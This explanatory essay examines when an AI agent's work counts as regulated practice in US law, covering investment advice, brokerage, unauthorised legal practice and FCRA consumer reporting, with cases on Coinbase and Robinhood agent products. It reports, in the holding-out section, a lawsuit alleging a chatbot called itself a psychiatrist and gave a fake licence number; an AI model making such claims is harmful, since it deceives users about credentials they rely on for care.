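# When an AI agent's work counts as regulated professional practice: financial advice, credit reporting, law and medicine

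## How the law decides who is a regulated professional

Under occupational licensing, a government reserves certain work for people it has approved. Physicians, lawyers and nurses all need a licence to work in the United States, usually issued by a state under its own statute. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) estimates that licensing laws covered about 5% of the workforce in 1950 and cover more than 20% today.

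Some federal statutes work similarly but don't test anyone's competence. A firm that advises on securities for pay generally has to register. A company that compiles reports on consumers needs no federal licence, but it takes on duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970. All these laws use a functional trigger, a legal test that regulates someone because of what they do, whatever they call themselves.

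Legislators wrote most of these tests with people and firms in mind, but AI agents now do some of the same work. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that works on a task in several steps and can use tools or accounts. For example, it might compare several funds and then place the order.

### Conduct and holding out

Licensing laws contain two kinds of rule. A conduct rule forbids unlicensed people from doing work reserved for license holders. A holding-out rule forbids them from presenting themselves as licensed or qualified, even if they never do that work.

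New York restricts both the practice of licensed professions and the use of their titles. According to provisions published by the New York State Education Department, anyone who, without authority, practises a licensed profession, offers to practise it or holds themselves out as able to practise it commits a class E felony. The department's text on titles lists unauthorised use of a protected professional title as a separate, lesser offence, a class A misdemeanor, which a person can commit without ever practising.

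The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) sorts a state's options by the same distinction. A licence protects both the title and the work. State certification protects only the title, so anyone may do the job but only certified people may use the title. Registration requires people to put their names on a list before they start work, and protects no title. The labels are unreliable, though. Many states call nursing assistants "certified", but nobody may do the job in a federally regulated nursing home without the credential, so it is in substance a licence.

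Holding out is the easier of the two to prove, because the claim itself is the breach. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies over a chatbot that, the board alleges, called itself a doctor of psychiatry and gave a fake licence number. Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen point out in the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI* that the board alleged no injury and did not contend that the chatbot's answers were clinically wrong. They expect few cases this blatant, since companies have good reason to stop their chatbots from claiming credentials. That would leave regulators with the conduct rules, which are harder to apply.

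### The parts of a conduct rule

A conduct rule usually covers a person only if they perform a listed activity for somebody else, and do so for pay or as a business. In the advice professions, the service often must also be tailored to the client's circumstances. Under some rules, it also matters whether the person has discretion, meaning authority to decide on and carry out transactions without the client's approval of each one.

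Selling houses gives a simple example. Under the Iowa Legislature's *Real Estate Brokers and Salespersons*, a broker is a person "acting for another for a fee, commission, or other compensation or promise" who does any of nine kinds of listed act, among them negotiating a sale, helping to find buyers and preparing offers to purchase. Suppose a woman finds a buyer for her neighbour's house and negotiates the price in return for a 2% commission. She needs a licence, even if she never does it again, because a single act is enough. Now take the elements away one at a time:

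- She sells her own house. The work is the same, but she is no longer acting for another, and the statute exempts owners.
- She helps the neighbour as a favour, with no payment or promise of any. The fee is missing.
- The neighbour pays her to repaint the kitchen before the sale. She is working for another and for pay, but painting is not a listed act.

Her negotiating skill and the risk to the buyer are the same whether the house is hers or the neighbour's. Whether she needs a licence depends only on the legal elements.

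Legislatures can define a regulated activity in fine detail. In Iowa, an unlicensed auctioneer may set the time and place of a sale, advertise it briefly and call for bids, but may not explain the purchase contract to a prospective buyer or advise the owner about selling beyond what the auction requires. The chapter also exempts an owner's representative who arranges one isolated rental, but the exemption ends when the rentals become a regular series. Discretion alone does not trigger the Iowa rule, though securities law gives it more weight. Someone with a power of attorney to close a contract in the owner's place is exempt in Iowa unless they do this repeatedly for pay as part of a property management or brokerage business.

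In Iowa, the fit to a client's facts determines only when a broker must disclose whom the broker represents. The duty arises with "specific assistance", which includes taking confidential details of a client's finances but not answering general factual questions about an advertised house. In the law on legal practice, a similar distinction decides whether someone has practised law at all. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) write in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* that nonlawyers may give general legal information, but only licensed lawyers may apply the law to a particular person's situation. They add that, with some exceptions, the test depends on the function performed, not on whether the advice comes from a person, a book or a chatbot.

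On that reading, they classed 58.4% of the responses they collected from 23 AI models as unauthorised practice. They built their scenarios from 65 cases in which courts had found unauthorised practice, and wrote the follow-up prompts to draw out help that nonlawyers may not give. The figure therefore measures how models respond to such requests, not how common the requests are.

Other elements are hard to identify when the service is a chatbot. With a human professional, an appointment, a fee and a consulting room help mark when treatment begins. The Petrie-Flom Center essay notes that a chatbot is available at all hours, usually for a flat subscription, through the same interface for homework, entertainment and distress. Paying for the subscription therefore doesn't show whether any given conversation was a professional service.

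### Why legislatures license, and the standing objection

The classic justification for licensing is that clients cannot judge what they are buying. *Dent v. West Virginia*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1889, concerned a physician who had practised for about six years and held a diploma from a Cincinnati medical college. The state board of health refused him a certificate because it did not consider the college reputable, and a court fined him $50 for continuing to practise. The Supreme Court upheld the statute. Justice Field wrote that anyone may need a doctor but "comparatively few can judge of the qualifications of learning and skill", so patients have to rely on the licence.

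Mistakes in these fields can also cause serious and sometimes irreversible harm. Escher and colleagues give the example of immigrants who relied on unlicensed advisers, missed deadlines for legal residency and faced deportation. Licensing across occupations fits this rationale reasonably well. Carollo and colleagues traced state and federal licensing laws from 1870 to 2020 and found that legislatures were more likely to license occupations in which errors have serious consequences for consumers, and tended to license them earlier.

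The leading American case on conflicts of interest is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc* (1963), about an investment newsletter with roughly 5,000 subscribers. Six times in 1960, the publisher bought shares in a company, recommended them to subscribers as a long-term investment, and sold its own holding at a profit within days as the price rose. The Court held that the regulator could compel the publisher to disclose this practice, even if its advice was honest, without proving that it meant to harm anyone or that any subscriber had lost money. The Court drew on a study behind the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The study warned that an adviser's own financial interest might colour the advice without the adviser noticing, and quoted a leading adviser who emphasised such subconscious motives.

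These reasons do not justify a licence for every job. Nebraska's code, which the National Governors Association cites, treats licensing as most appropriate when the potential harm is great enough, practitioners work too independently for close supervision, the reserved work is clearly defined and distinct from that of other professions, and the work does not consist mostly of things ordinary people do anyway. Chatbots mostly offer conversation, which fits the last two conditions badly because it is hard to define as one profession's work and ordinary people do it all the time.

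Economists have long objected that licensing also protects existing licence holders by limiting competition, which raises prices. The economics site Econlib puts the increase at 3 to 13%, with mixed evidence on whether quality improves. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensing reduces occupational surplus, which is roughly the total benefit that workers and consumers get from an occupation, by an average of 12%. They also find that consumers' greater willingness to pay offsets 80% of the higher prices, so consumers do seem to value licensing. Their estimate comes from occupations that some states license and others do not, so it is weak evidence about medicine and law, which every state licenses.

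The blog Conversable Economist (2026), citing work by Gottlieb and Nicholson, reports that the US population grew by 50% between 1980 and 2025, while first-year places in MD programmes grew by 34%. The US has 2.7 practising physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.8 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In law, Escher and colleagues cite research showing that lawyers make more complaints about unauthorised practice than consumers do. In Iowa, an association of brokers can itself ask a court to stop an unlicensed rival.

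Carollo and colleagues think both motives are real, and their data support this. Across nine large occupations, the chance that a state regulated an occupation rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of the founding of a state professional association. If a rule exists because clients cannot detect bad advice, it serves the same purpose when software produces the advice. If it exists to keep out cheap competitors, software is the cheapest yet, and for many people the alternative is no professional at all. Utah's courts have taken this lack of alternatives seriously. In *How AI-powered access to justice is impacting unauthorized practice of law regulations* (Butler, 2026), Nathanael Player, director of the courts' self-help centre, describes a trial scheme that compares new legal services with the "absolute nothing" most people have now.

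### Legal agents and AI agents

The word "agent" has an older meaning in law that is easy to confuse with its meaning in "AI agent". The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another person, the legal agent, shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The agent owes the principal loyalty in everything connected with the relationship.

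A person can be a legal agent without being paid. The Ninth Circuit's *Agent and Principal*, a model instruction for federal juries, allows for an agent who receives no compensation. The licensing statute doesn't cover a woman who sells her neighbour's house as a favour, but she may well be the neighbour's legal agent and owe the neighbour loyalty.

An AI agent is software that engineers call an agent because it acts, but the name has no legal effect. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes AI agents as lacking legal personhood but able to do things that would be civil or criminal wrongs if a human did them. Whether the law could treat software as a legal agent is a separate, disputed question.

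An AI agent's work involves a developer, a deployer and a user. The developer builds the AI model. The deployer offers the model to the public as a particular service, or uses it in its own business. The user gives the agent its task. If a bank licenses a model and puts it into its app as a savings adviser, the bank is the deployer and its customer is the user. One company can have two of these roles. OpenAI, for example, is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. Some of the people with the most at stake have none of these roles, such as a tenant who may never use the AI system that a landlord uses to screen their application.

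Lawmakers have to choose where on this chain to place responsibility. A New York bill, S7263, would place it on the "proprietor" of a chatbot, meaning whoever owns, operates or deploys it. The bill, which the state Senate had advanced by March 2026, would exempt outside developers that only license the underlying technology (Yolin, 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*). Its sponsor argued that the standard for a person who impersonates a doctor should apply to chatbots too (Gonzalez, 2026, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*). The exemption is debatable, because developers' decisions affect what deployers offer. Escher and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025, gave far less legal advice than its Claude Fable 5, which came out in 2026 after the company had dropped its guidance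 against such advice.

### The duties, and who owes them

The duties of care, loyalty and disclosure recur across the regulated professions. Care means doing the work with reasonable skill and diligence. Loyalty means putting the client's interests ahead of one's own and other people's. Disclosure means telling the client anything that would reasonably affect the client's decision, including any interest the professional has in the outcome.

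Lawyers call care and loyalty together a fiduciary duty, a duty to act for another person's benefit. Disclosure is tied to loyalty because it can make a conflict of interest permissible. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, but only if the agent acts in good faith, deals fairly and discloses every material fact that the agent knows or should know. The agent can leave out facts that the principal already knows or does not want to hear. In Iowa, brokers owe their clients care, loyalty and disclosure. A seller's broker there who knows of a serious hidden defect generally has to tell the buyer as well.

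The Iowa Legislature imposed these duties on a "licensee", so they don't cover an unlicensed seller, even though that seller breaks the conduct rule. Escher and colleagues describe the same problem in legal practice, where a nonlawyer who gives bad advice is generally not liable for malpractice because there was never a lawyer-client relationship to support the claim. A person who does regulated work unlawfully can therefore owe the client less than a licensed professional would.

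For that reason, two questions need separate answers whenever an AI agent does work of this kind: whether the work meets the legal test for the regulated activity and, if it does, which person owes the duties of care, loyalty and disclosure to those it affects. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, suggests that regulators may have to state explicitly that certain acts carry the same fiduciary duties whether a human or an AI system performs them. That would still not settle who must discharge those duties. In the discussion that Butler reports, the legal editor Cathy Cunningham argued that AI cannot commit unauthorised practice because it is not a person. Player replied that the corporation behind the AI is a person, but admitted that nobody yet knows whether any consequence follows.

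## Advising on investments and placing trades

American securities law regulates advice and trading separately. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people who give paid advice on securities, such as shares, bonds and units in investment funds. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers brokers, who carry out trades for other people. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces both. Advisers and brokers generally have to register, and advisers also owe clients a fiduciary duty. An AI agent that recommends a fund and then buys it does some of the work each statute describes.

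### Who counts as an investment adviser

Section 202(a)(11) of the Advisers Act defines an investment adviser as any person who, for compensation, engages in the business of advising others, directly or in writing, on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them. The definition also covers anyone who, for compensation and as part of a regular business, issues analyses or reports on securities, even if they never recommend buying.

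Under the Act, a "person" is a human being or a company, so the adviser, if there is one, is the AI model's developer or the deployer of a financial app. Whether that company meets the rest of the definition depends on what it offers, and the answer can differ for a free general chatbot, a general chatbot sold by subscription and an agent with access to a user's portfolio.

The two chatbots differ on the element of compensation. Release IA-1092, the SEC staff's 1987 interpretation of the definition, treats any economic benefit as compensation, even if the client pays no separate fee for the advice or the money comes from somebody else. A free chatbot without advertising probably does not meet this element, though a free version that exists to sell subscriptions is a closer case. If a broker pays the chatbot's owner for each user who opens an account, that payment is probably compensation.

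If a user pays $20 a month for a general chatbot and asks it about recipes, homework and shares, the subscription is probably compensation for advice, most clearly where the company advertises help with investing as something subscribers get. The company can argue that the fee buys access to software, since the price would be the same if the user never mentioned investing. But the Act's main definition refers simply to "compensation", whereas brokers who give advice as an incidental part of their work escape the definition only if they receive no "special compensation" for it. This difference suggests that Congress did not intend the main definition to require a separate charge. The staff's interpretation also counts a single fee that covers advice together with other services. The same reasoning applies to an agent with portfolio access, whether its owner charges a subscription or takes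 a share of trading revenue.

The company must also be in the business of advising. According to the 1987 release, advice need not be its main activity. The company meets this test if it presents itself as an adviser, charges separately for advice, or gives specific advice more than rarely. Specific advice includes recommending a particular fund or a category such as medical technology shares. The owner of a general chatbot may not present itself as an adviser or charge separately for advice, but the chatbot's scale makes it hard to argue that specific advice is rare. If one conversation in a thousand ends in a specific recommendation, a service with 100 million conversations a day makes 100,000 recommendations daily. The owner's best reply is that it sells a general tool that some people use for investing, as they might use a spreadsheet. That reply is more convincing if the chatbot doesn't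 pick investments on request.

Software can give advice in the legal sense. Robo-advisers are firms whose algorithms choose a portfolio based on a customer's answers to a questionnaire, and the SEC has long regulated them as investment advisers. Futures law defines advisers similarly. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a federal appeals court held that a company selling a program that produced buy and sell signals for currency futures was a commodity trading adviser.

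The advice also has to concern securities. Explaining how an index fund works is education, because it includes no recommendation on whether to buy one. But the staff's interpretation doesn't require the advice to name a fund, and it can cover a general opinion that securities are better than other investments. An agent that only buys Bitcoin, which US regulators treat as a commodity, is probably not advising on securities.

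### The publisher's exclusion

The requirement that advice fit the client's circumstances comes from the Act's exclusion for publishers, not from its definition of an adviser. The Act excludes several groups who would otherwise qualify as advisers, among them banks, lawyers and accountants whose advice is incidental to their profession, and publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications of "general and regular circulation". A chatbot's owner would most likely rely on the publisher exclusion.

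The leading case is *Lowe v. SEC*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1985. In 1981, the SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory firm after he was convicted of offences that included misappropriating a client's money. Lowe kept publishing newsletters that commented on the markets and recommended particular shares to thousands of subscribers, and the SEC sued to stop him.

The Court held that the newsletters fell within the exclusion, so Lowe could publish them without registering. It considered them genuine because they contained disinterested commentary and not paid promotion. It also considered their circulation general and regular, because anyone could subscribe and Lowe did not time them to market events. The Court accepted this even though Lowe had advertised one newsletter as twice-monthly and produced only eight issues in 15 months.

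The Court based this result on its view that Congress had meant to regulate personal advice. A publisher stays outside the Act as long as its communications with subscribers remain "entirely impersonal" and do not develop into a fiduciary relationship with individuals. Nobody had shown that Lowe's subscribers received advice fitted to their own portfolios or needs. Three justices would have decided the case for Lowe on First Amendment grounds instead.

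A chatbot resembles Lowe's newsletter in that anyone can use it and its commentary is disinterested, unless somebody pays for favourable mentions. But a chatbot doesn't publish issues or follow a schedule. It writes each answer for one user, and usually nobody else sees it. If thousands of people ask how index funds charge fees, they will all get much the same explanation, which is close to impersonal. If one of them enters their age, savings and debts and asks which fund to buy, the answer responds to that person's needs. An agent that reads the user's holdings before it answers gives advice fitted to a specific portfolio.

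The chatbot works out how a recommendation applies to the user, whereas a newsletter's reader has to do that alone. The owner therefore could not convincingly compare the two and argue that the user did the personalising. A federal court in Illinois considered an early internet version of this problem in *SEC v. Park* (2000), about a stock picker known as Tokyo Joe who sold access to emails and a chat room. The judge refused to dismiss the SEC's claim that he was an unregistered adviser.

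Automatic trading makes the exclusion even harder to use. In 2006 the SEC settled a case against Weiss Research, a newsletter publisher that it treated as an unregistered adviser. Subscribers could arrange for brokers to carry out Weiss's recommendations automatically. The settlement doesn't bind any court, and Weiss neither admitted nor denied the findings, but the arrangement looks a lot like having an AI agent act on its own recommendations.

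### Who counts as a broker

Section 3(a)(4) of the Exchange Act defines a broker as any person "engaged in the business of effecting transactions in securities for the account of others". The words "person" and "business" raise the same issues as they do in the Advisers Act. An agent that trades in a user's account is clearly trading for the account of someone other than its developer.

The statute does not define "effecting transactions", so courts look at how far a person takes part in the main stages of a trade, including finding investors, recommending securities, negotiating terms, handling orders and holding money. They also ask whether the person earns a fee on each trade. The definition does not mention payment, but the SEC has long treated such fees as a "hallmark" of a broker, as Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset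 Securities Interfaces* (2026) notes.

A chatbot that only talks, whether free or paid, does not effect transactions. An agent with access to an account may choose the security, time and price and then send the order, but the user's brokerage firm executes it. Human advisers with authority over a client's account routinely send orders to a broker in the same way. They charge the client a flat fee and usually don't need to register as brokers. A developer that charges a flat subscription is in a similar position, but one that takes a cut of each trade looks much more like a broker.

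The closest court decision on software is *SEC v. Coinbase* (2024). The SEC alleged that the crypto exchange Coinbase had acted as an unregistered broker by offering wallet software that let users trade from crypto wallets they controlled themselves, for a 1% fee. Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed that claim. She found that Coinbase had no control over users' assets or trades, and that showing users prices from several venues did not amount to routing orders or recommending investments. What helped Coinbase most was that users made the decisions, which would not be true of an agent that chooses the trade.

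### What regulators allow software to do

On 13 April 2026, the SEC's staff said that companies offering certain programs for trading crypto asset securities, which are securities in the form of digital tokens, need not register as brokers if they meet 12 conditions. According to Baker Botts' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Crypto Asset Securities*, the user of such a program specifies a trade, the program converts this into commands that a blockchain can read, and the user signs and sends the commands from their own wallet.

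The conditions and exclusions keep the company's role close to translation. The law firm Dechert reports that the company may not exercise discretion over trades, encourage users to make specific trades, or recommend or comment on them. The statement does not protect companies that negotiate trades, hold users' money, take or route orders, or execute or settle trades, according to Fintech and Digital Assets. The company may charge users a fee per trade, despite the SEC's usual view of such fees, but may not accept payment from a trading firm for sending it customers' orders (known as payment for order flow).

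The protection is also legally weak. The law firm Pillsbury describes the statement as non-binding and an interim step while the SEC considers the structure of crypto markets. Unless the SEC acts first, the staff will treat it as withdrawn after five years, in April 2031. SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's main trade association, asked the SEC in June to take public comment and write formal rules instead.

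By analogy, the statement helps only AI agents that carry out specific instructions. An agent that is told to "buy 50 of this token, at no more than $4 each" and prepares the command for the user to sign is close to what the staff had in mind. If the user asks the agent to choose a promising token, the agent makes a recommendation, and if it completes the purchase itself, it also exercises discretion. Either would take its provider outside the statement. The statement does not cover an agent that buys ordinary shares through a brokerage account, because it applies only to crypto asset securities that users trade from their own wallets. It also does not exempt anyone from registering as an investment adviser.

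A month earlier, on 17 March 2026, the staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives, took a similar position on Phantom Technologies, a maker of crypto wallet software. Phantom wanted to let its users trade derivatives through registered firms without itself registering as an introducing broker, a business that finds customers or takes their orders for futures but does not hold their money. In Letter 26-09, a no-action letter, the staff said they would not recommend enforcement if Phantom did what it had described.

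The staff agreed, subject to ten conditions. Manatt's *The CFTC Just Drew a Line Between Wallets and Brokers* lists the products users may trade, including event contracts (bets on whether something will happen) and perpetual contracts (futures with no expiry date). According to TradeInformer's *CFTC gives Phantom wallet no-action relief on introducing broker registration*, Phantom may not have authority over customers' funds, give investment advice or take part in clearing or settling trades.

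The letter protects only Phantom, and only in a role that Valdez, Yatter and colleagues (2026) describe as passive in *What the CFTC's New No-Action Relief Really Means for Self-Custody Crypto Wallets*. They think the letter still indicates when the CFTC would expect other technology companies to register. The two agencies' staff have thus agreed that software can carry a customer's instructions to the market without its maker becoming a broker, provided that it doesn't advise or decide, which are the main things people want AI agents to do.

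### One purchase in four steps

Suppose a woman pays $20 a month for a general AI agent and connects it to her brokerage account, which holds $15,000. The agent's provider is not registered as an adviser or a broker. She asks about index funds, and the agent gradually takes over more of the work. The table gives the likely result for the provider at each step.

| What the agent does | Investment adviser? | Broker? |
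|---|---|---|
| 1. Explains what index funds are | Probably not | No |
| 2. Names a fund for her | Probably | Probably not |
| 3. Drafts the order for her approval | Probably | Probably not, if the company earns nothing per trade |
| 4. Buys without her approval | Very probably | Uncertain |

At step 1, the agent explains that an index fund holds the shares in a market index and usually charges low fees. It doesn't say whether she should buy one. If it added that index funds are a better investment than gold, the company would be closer to giving advice, but it could still argue that the answer was impersonal, as Lowe's newsletters were.

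At step 2, the agent looks at her holdings, asks when she will need the money and names one fund. The company now easily meets most elements of the adviser definition. The agent recommends a particular security, and it presumably does so for many other subscribers, so the advice is neither rare nor isolated. The recommendation is tailored to her portfolio, which probably rules out the publisher's exclusion. Compensation is the element most open to dispute. If she used a free version and nobody else paid the company for her business, the company might fall outside the definition even though she received the same advice.

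At step 3, the agent fills in the fund's name, the amount and the order type, and she presses a button to approve the order. The recommendation has already settled whether the company is an adviser, so preparing the form adds little on that question. Under the broker test, the company can argue that she made the decision and her brokerage firm took the order, much as Coinbase argued about its wallet. The argument is weaker than Coinbase's because the agent also recommended the trade. A commission on each order would weaken it further and might well make the company a broker.

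At step 4, she tells the agent to invest the money sensibly and switches off approvals. The agent now has discretion in the ordinary sense. A company can be an adviser under the Advisers Act without having discretion, but the agent's discretion leaves this company almost no room to claim that it merely published information. It is harder to say whether the company is also a broker. If it earns only the subscription fee and a registered firm executes the orders, it resembles a human adviser who manages accounts. If it earns money on each trade, it probably meets the definitions of both adviser and broker.

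The company's best defence at step 4 is that she is trading for herself with a tool. This defence is strong if she has fixed the details. For example, an instruction to buy $100 of a named fund on the first of every month leaves the agent nothing to decide, and banks have offered standing orders for decades. The defence is weak if she only tells the agent to "invest the money sensibly", because the agent then has to choose the fund.

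### How Coinbase and Robinhood have positioned their agents

Companies already sell services that match steps 3 and 4, and they take opposite views of what the law requires. In June 2026, Coinbase launched Coinbase Advisor, a chatbot in its app that recommends a mix of crypto, shares and derivatives based on the goals and risk preferences customers give it. Coinbase says that every recommendation is personalised and that every action needs the customer's approval. Turner reports in *Coinbase Launches AI Investment Adviser in Major Test for Financial Regulation* that once the customer confirms, the tool can send the order to the business that handles the trade.

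Coinbase Advisors' *Form CRS* (2026) identifies the investment adviser as a company, Coinbase Advisors, LLC, although Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that Coinbase had registered "the AI agent itself". Form CRS is the summary for retail customers of Form ADV, the document advisers use to register. *Coinbase Advisors*, a profile by the data company FINTRX, dates the registration to 27 May 2026 and lists five employees. Coinbase Advisors is also registered as a commodity trading adviser, which covers its advice on futures.

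The form describes the service as non-discretionary advice. Coinbase Advisors does not manage or monitor customers' accounts, but it promises periodic reviews of the language model's output. Other firms, some of them its affiliates, provide the brokerage. Customers pay no advisory fee, but the company may receive a share of what its affiliates earn from their trades, which creates a conflict of interest. Early access requires a Coinbase One membership. Coinbase registered an adviser that does not charge separately for advice, which is consistent with the broad reading of "compensation", but this is weak evidence of what the law requires because a company may register simply to be safe.

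Advisers that manage less than $100 million usually register with a state, not the SEC. One exception is for internet advisers, whose software must generate all their advice from information that clients supply through a website or app. Coinbase Advisors probably relies on this exemption or a similar one, though its form does not name the internet exemption. The company manages no accounts, so it could not qualify for SEC registration on size, and according to the form it delivers automated advice "solely" through a digital interface.

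Coinbase's other product, Coinbase for Agents, introduced on 11 June 2026, lets customers connect an outside AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude to their accounts. The agent can then trade crypto, futures and US shares. Customers can cap the size of each order and the total over 24 hours, but Coinbase applies no cap unless they set one. No tool lets an agent withdraw money from Coinbase, except to make small payments for data.

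The amount of human approval can depend on which model the customer connects. In Coinbase's tests, Claude showed a preview and asked the user to confirm, while ChatGPT created the order in one turn. The same connection can therefore be at step 3 with one developer's model and at step 4 with another's. Less capable models in the tests sometimes ordered the wrong product.

Coinbase's documentation makes users "solely responsible" for reviewing and authorising every trade, but its launch announcement suggested they could supervise less closely. The company wrote "Set it and forget it" about an example agent that studies 30 days of prices, picks the best hour to buy the cryptocurrency ether, and then spends $20 at that hour every day for two weeks.

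Robinhood, an online broker, launched a similar service on 27 May 2026. Finder says Robinhood reported that about 200,000 customers had opened accounts for it and traded more than $1.6 billion. Customers fund a separate account and must approve each trade by default, but they can choose to let an agent trade without their involvement. Robinhood states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" third-party agents and that customers bear all the risk of their orders.

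That position is easiest to defend when the customer brings an outside agent. Robinhood is already a registered broker, and someone else's software is giving the advice. If anyone has become an unregistered adviser, it is more likely the outside developer, who may have built a general assistant without considering securities law.

Robinhood now also offers agents inside its own app, where the argument is harder to make. Its *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees testing a pre-release version, describes a "first-party experience" in which Robinhood supplies the tools and the interface and Anthropic supplies the model. The terms state that the agent is not an investment adviser and that its output is not a recommendation. They also allow it to trade as often as every minute without approval. The terms for customers may differ. But under a functional trigger, a disclaimer matters little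 if the agent chooses shares for a particular person.

A broker can give advice without registering as an adviser if the advice is solely incidental to its brokerage and it receives no special compensation for it. The SEC stated in 2019 that unlimited discretion over a customer's account goes beyond incidental advice. A broker whose AI agent has such discretion would therefore struggle to use this exclusion, unless it could show that the customer was actually making the decisions.

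### Questions the SEC has not answered

Brian Daly, who directs the SEC division responsible for investment advisers, has encouraged the industry to use AI but has not resolved these problems. In a speech to the American Bar Association on 2 December 2025, he made AI one of his division's four priorities, along with deregulation, modernisation and democratisation, according to Proskauer's *SEC Division of Investment Management Director Brian Daly Signals Innovation-Forward Agenda*. In January 2026 he supported advisers' use of AI in deciding how to vote clients' shares, but said AI that both gives advice and carries it out should not replace human judgement, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026).

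Daly came closest to addressing the definitions in a speech on 3 February 2026. He imagined investors questioning an AI agent from their fund or adviser instead of receiving a 200-page document, as they do now. Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026) lists issues he called unresolved, including whether such tools might count as marketing or investment advice, whether they might require registration, and who would be responsible for the information they generate. He offered no answers, but invited companies to propose pilot programmes or ask for no-action letters, and promised that "every idea will be heard" (MFDF, *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI*, 2026).

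Agents from a fund or a registered adviser are an easier case than agents from an AI company, because the fund or adviser is already regulated. In a letter to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, on 23 June 2026, Bill Foster, Brad Sherman and other House Democrats observed that AI companies had so far operated largely outside securities regulation, even though their systems were making or enabling investment decisions for ordinary investors (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They put 13 questions to the SEC, the seventh of which was when an AI agent or its developer would have to register as a broker, dealer or investment adviser.

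The letter also asks whether a customer's choice of an outside agent reduces any of the broker's own obligations, which include supervising activity and getting customers the best available price. This question directly challenges Robinhood's position. The letter then asks whether the companies that provide or control agents must act in users' best interests, and whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress. It urges the SEC to return to a proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software that the agency made in 2023 and withdrew in 2025.

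Foster and Sherman asked for written answers by 31 July. Two weeks after that deadline, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public response, and none seems to have appeared since. In October, *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) reported that the SEC's investment management director had told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI. Registered advisers can follow that advice because they know the Advisers Act applies whatever tools they use. It is less useful to a developer whose general assistant has started buying shares and who needs to know whether the Act applies at all.

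## Compiling reports on people for lenders, employers and landlords

An employer might ask an AI agent to research a job applicant, or a landlord might ask it to research someone who wants to rent a flat. In the United States, the FCRA governs much of this work. An investment adviser owes its duties to its client, but a consumer reporting agency owes many of its duties to the person it reports on, who usually didn't hire it and may never have heard of it.

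Congress passed the Act in 1970 to control a growing trade in personal files. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc*, Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's complaint in a current lawsuit over hiring software, recounts what the Act's sponsor, Senator William Proxmire, told the Senate about one company. He said it held files on 45 million people, with notes on drinking, marital discord and adultery that came largely from talking to neighbours. Under the Act, agencies must take reasonable steps to make their reports accurate, and people can see and dispute what an agency holds on them. A company outside the Act's definition of an agency has none of these agency duties, even if its report is wrong and someone loses a job because of it.

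### Two definitions that depend on each other

A consumer report is a communication by a consumer reporting agency of information that bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. The information must also be used, expected to be used or collected to help decide whether that person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or certain other things, such as renting a home.

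A consumer reporting agency is anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties", and does so for fees or dues or on a cooperative nonprofit basis.

These definitions are circular because a document is a consumer report only if an agency supplies it, and a company is an agency only if it sets out to supply consumer reports. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce the Act, call the two terms "mutually dependent". In practice, courts look at how the company intended its information to be used. The same statement about a person can therefore be a consumer report when one company supplies it but not when another does.

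Most companies that sell AI services easily meet the fee requirement. A service that is free to everyone and not run as a cooperative is harder to fit into the definition. An agency must also do this work regularly, so a person who looks into one tenant as a paid favour is probably not an agency, whereas in Iowa a single paid house sale makes someone a broker. Reporting need not be the company's main business, though, because the Act covers anyone who engages in it "in whole or in part".

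A company can meet the "assembling or evaluating" test by only gathering facts or by only scoring facts that others gathered. The Act also covers "other information on consumers" besides credit data, and it has no general exception for information that anyone could find online.

Finally, the report must go to a third party, so an employer that looks into its own applicants and keeps the results to itself doesn't meet this requirement. The Act also excludes reports solely about "transactions or experiences" between the consumer and whoever makes the report. A landlord can therefore tell another landlord that its former tenant paid late without becoming a consumer reporting agency.

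### Fannie Mae and the maker of a tool

In 2008, Richard and Kristin Zabriskie sold a home in a short sale, meaning that their lender agreed to let them sell it for less than they owed. When they later tried to refinance the mortgage on their next home, several lenders entered their details into Desktop Underwriter, a program owned by Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders. The lender also imports the borrower's credit reports, and the program produces a report on whether Fannie Mae would buy the loan. Three of the program's eight reports on the Zabriskies wrongly stated that they had been through a foreclosure in the past seven years. A jury awarded them $30,000.

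The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed the verdict two to one. Its original opinion of January 2019 was very favourable to software companies. The court reasoned that the lenders had assembled and evaluated the information, and that Fannie Mae had only made the tool they used.

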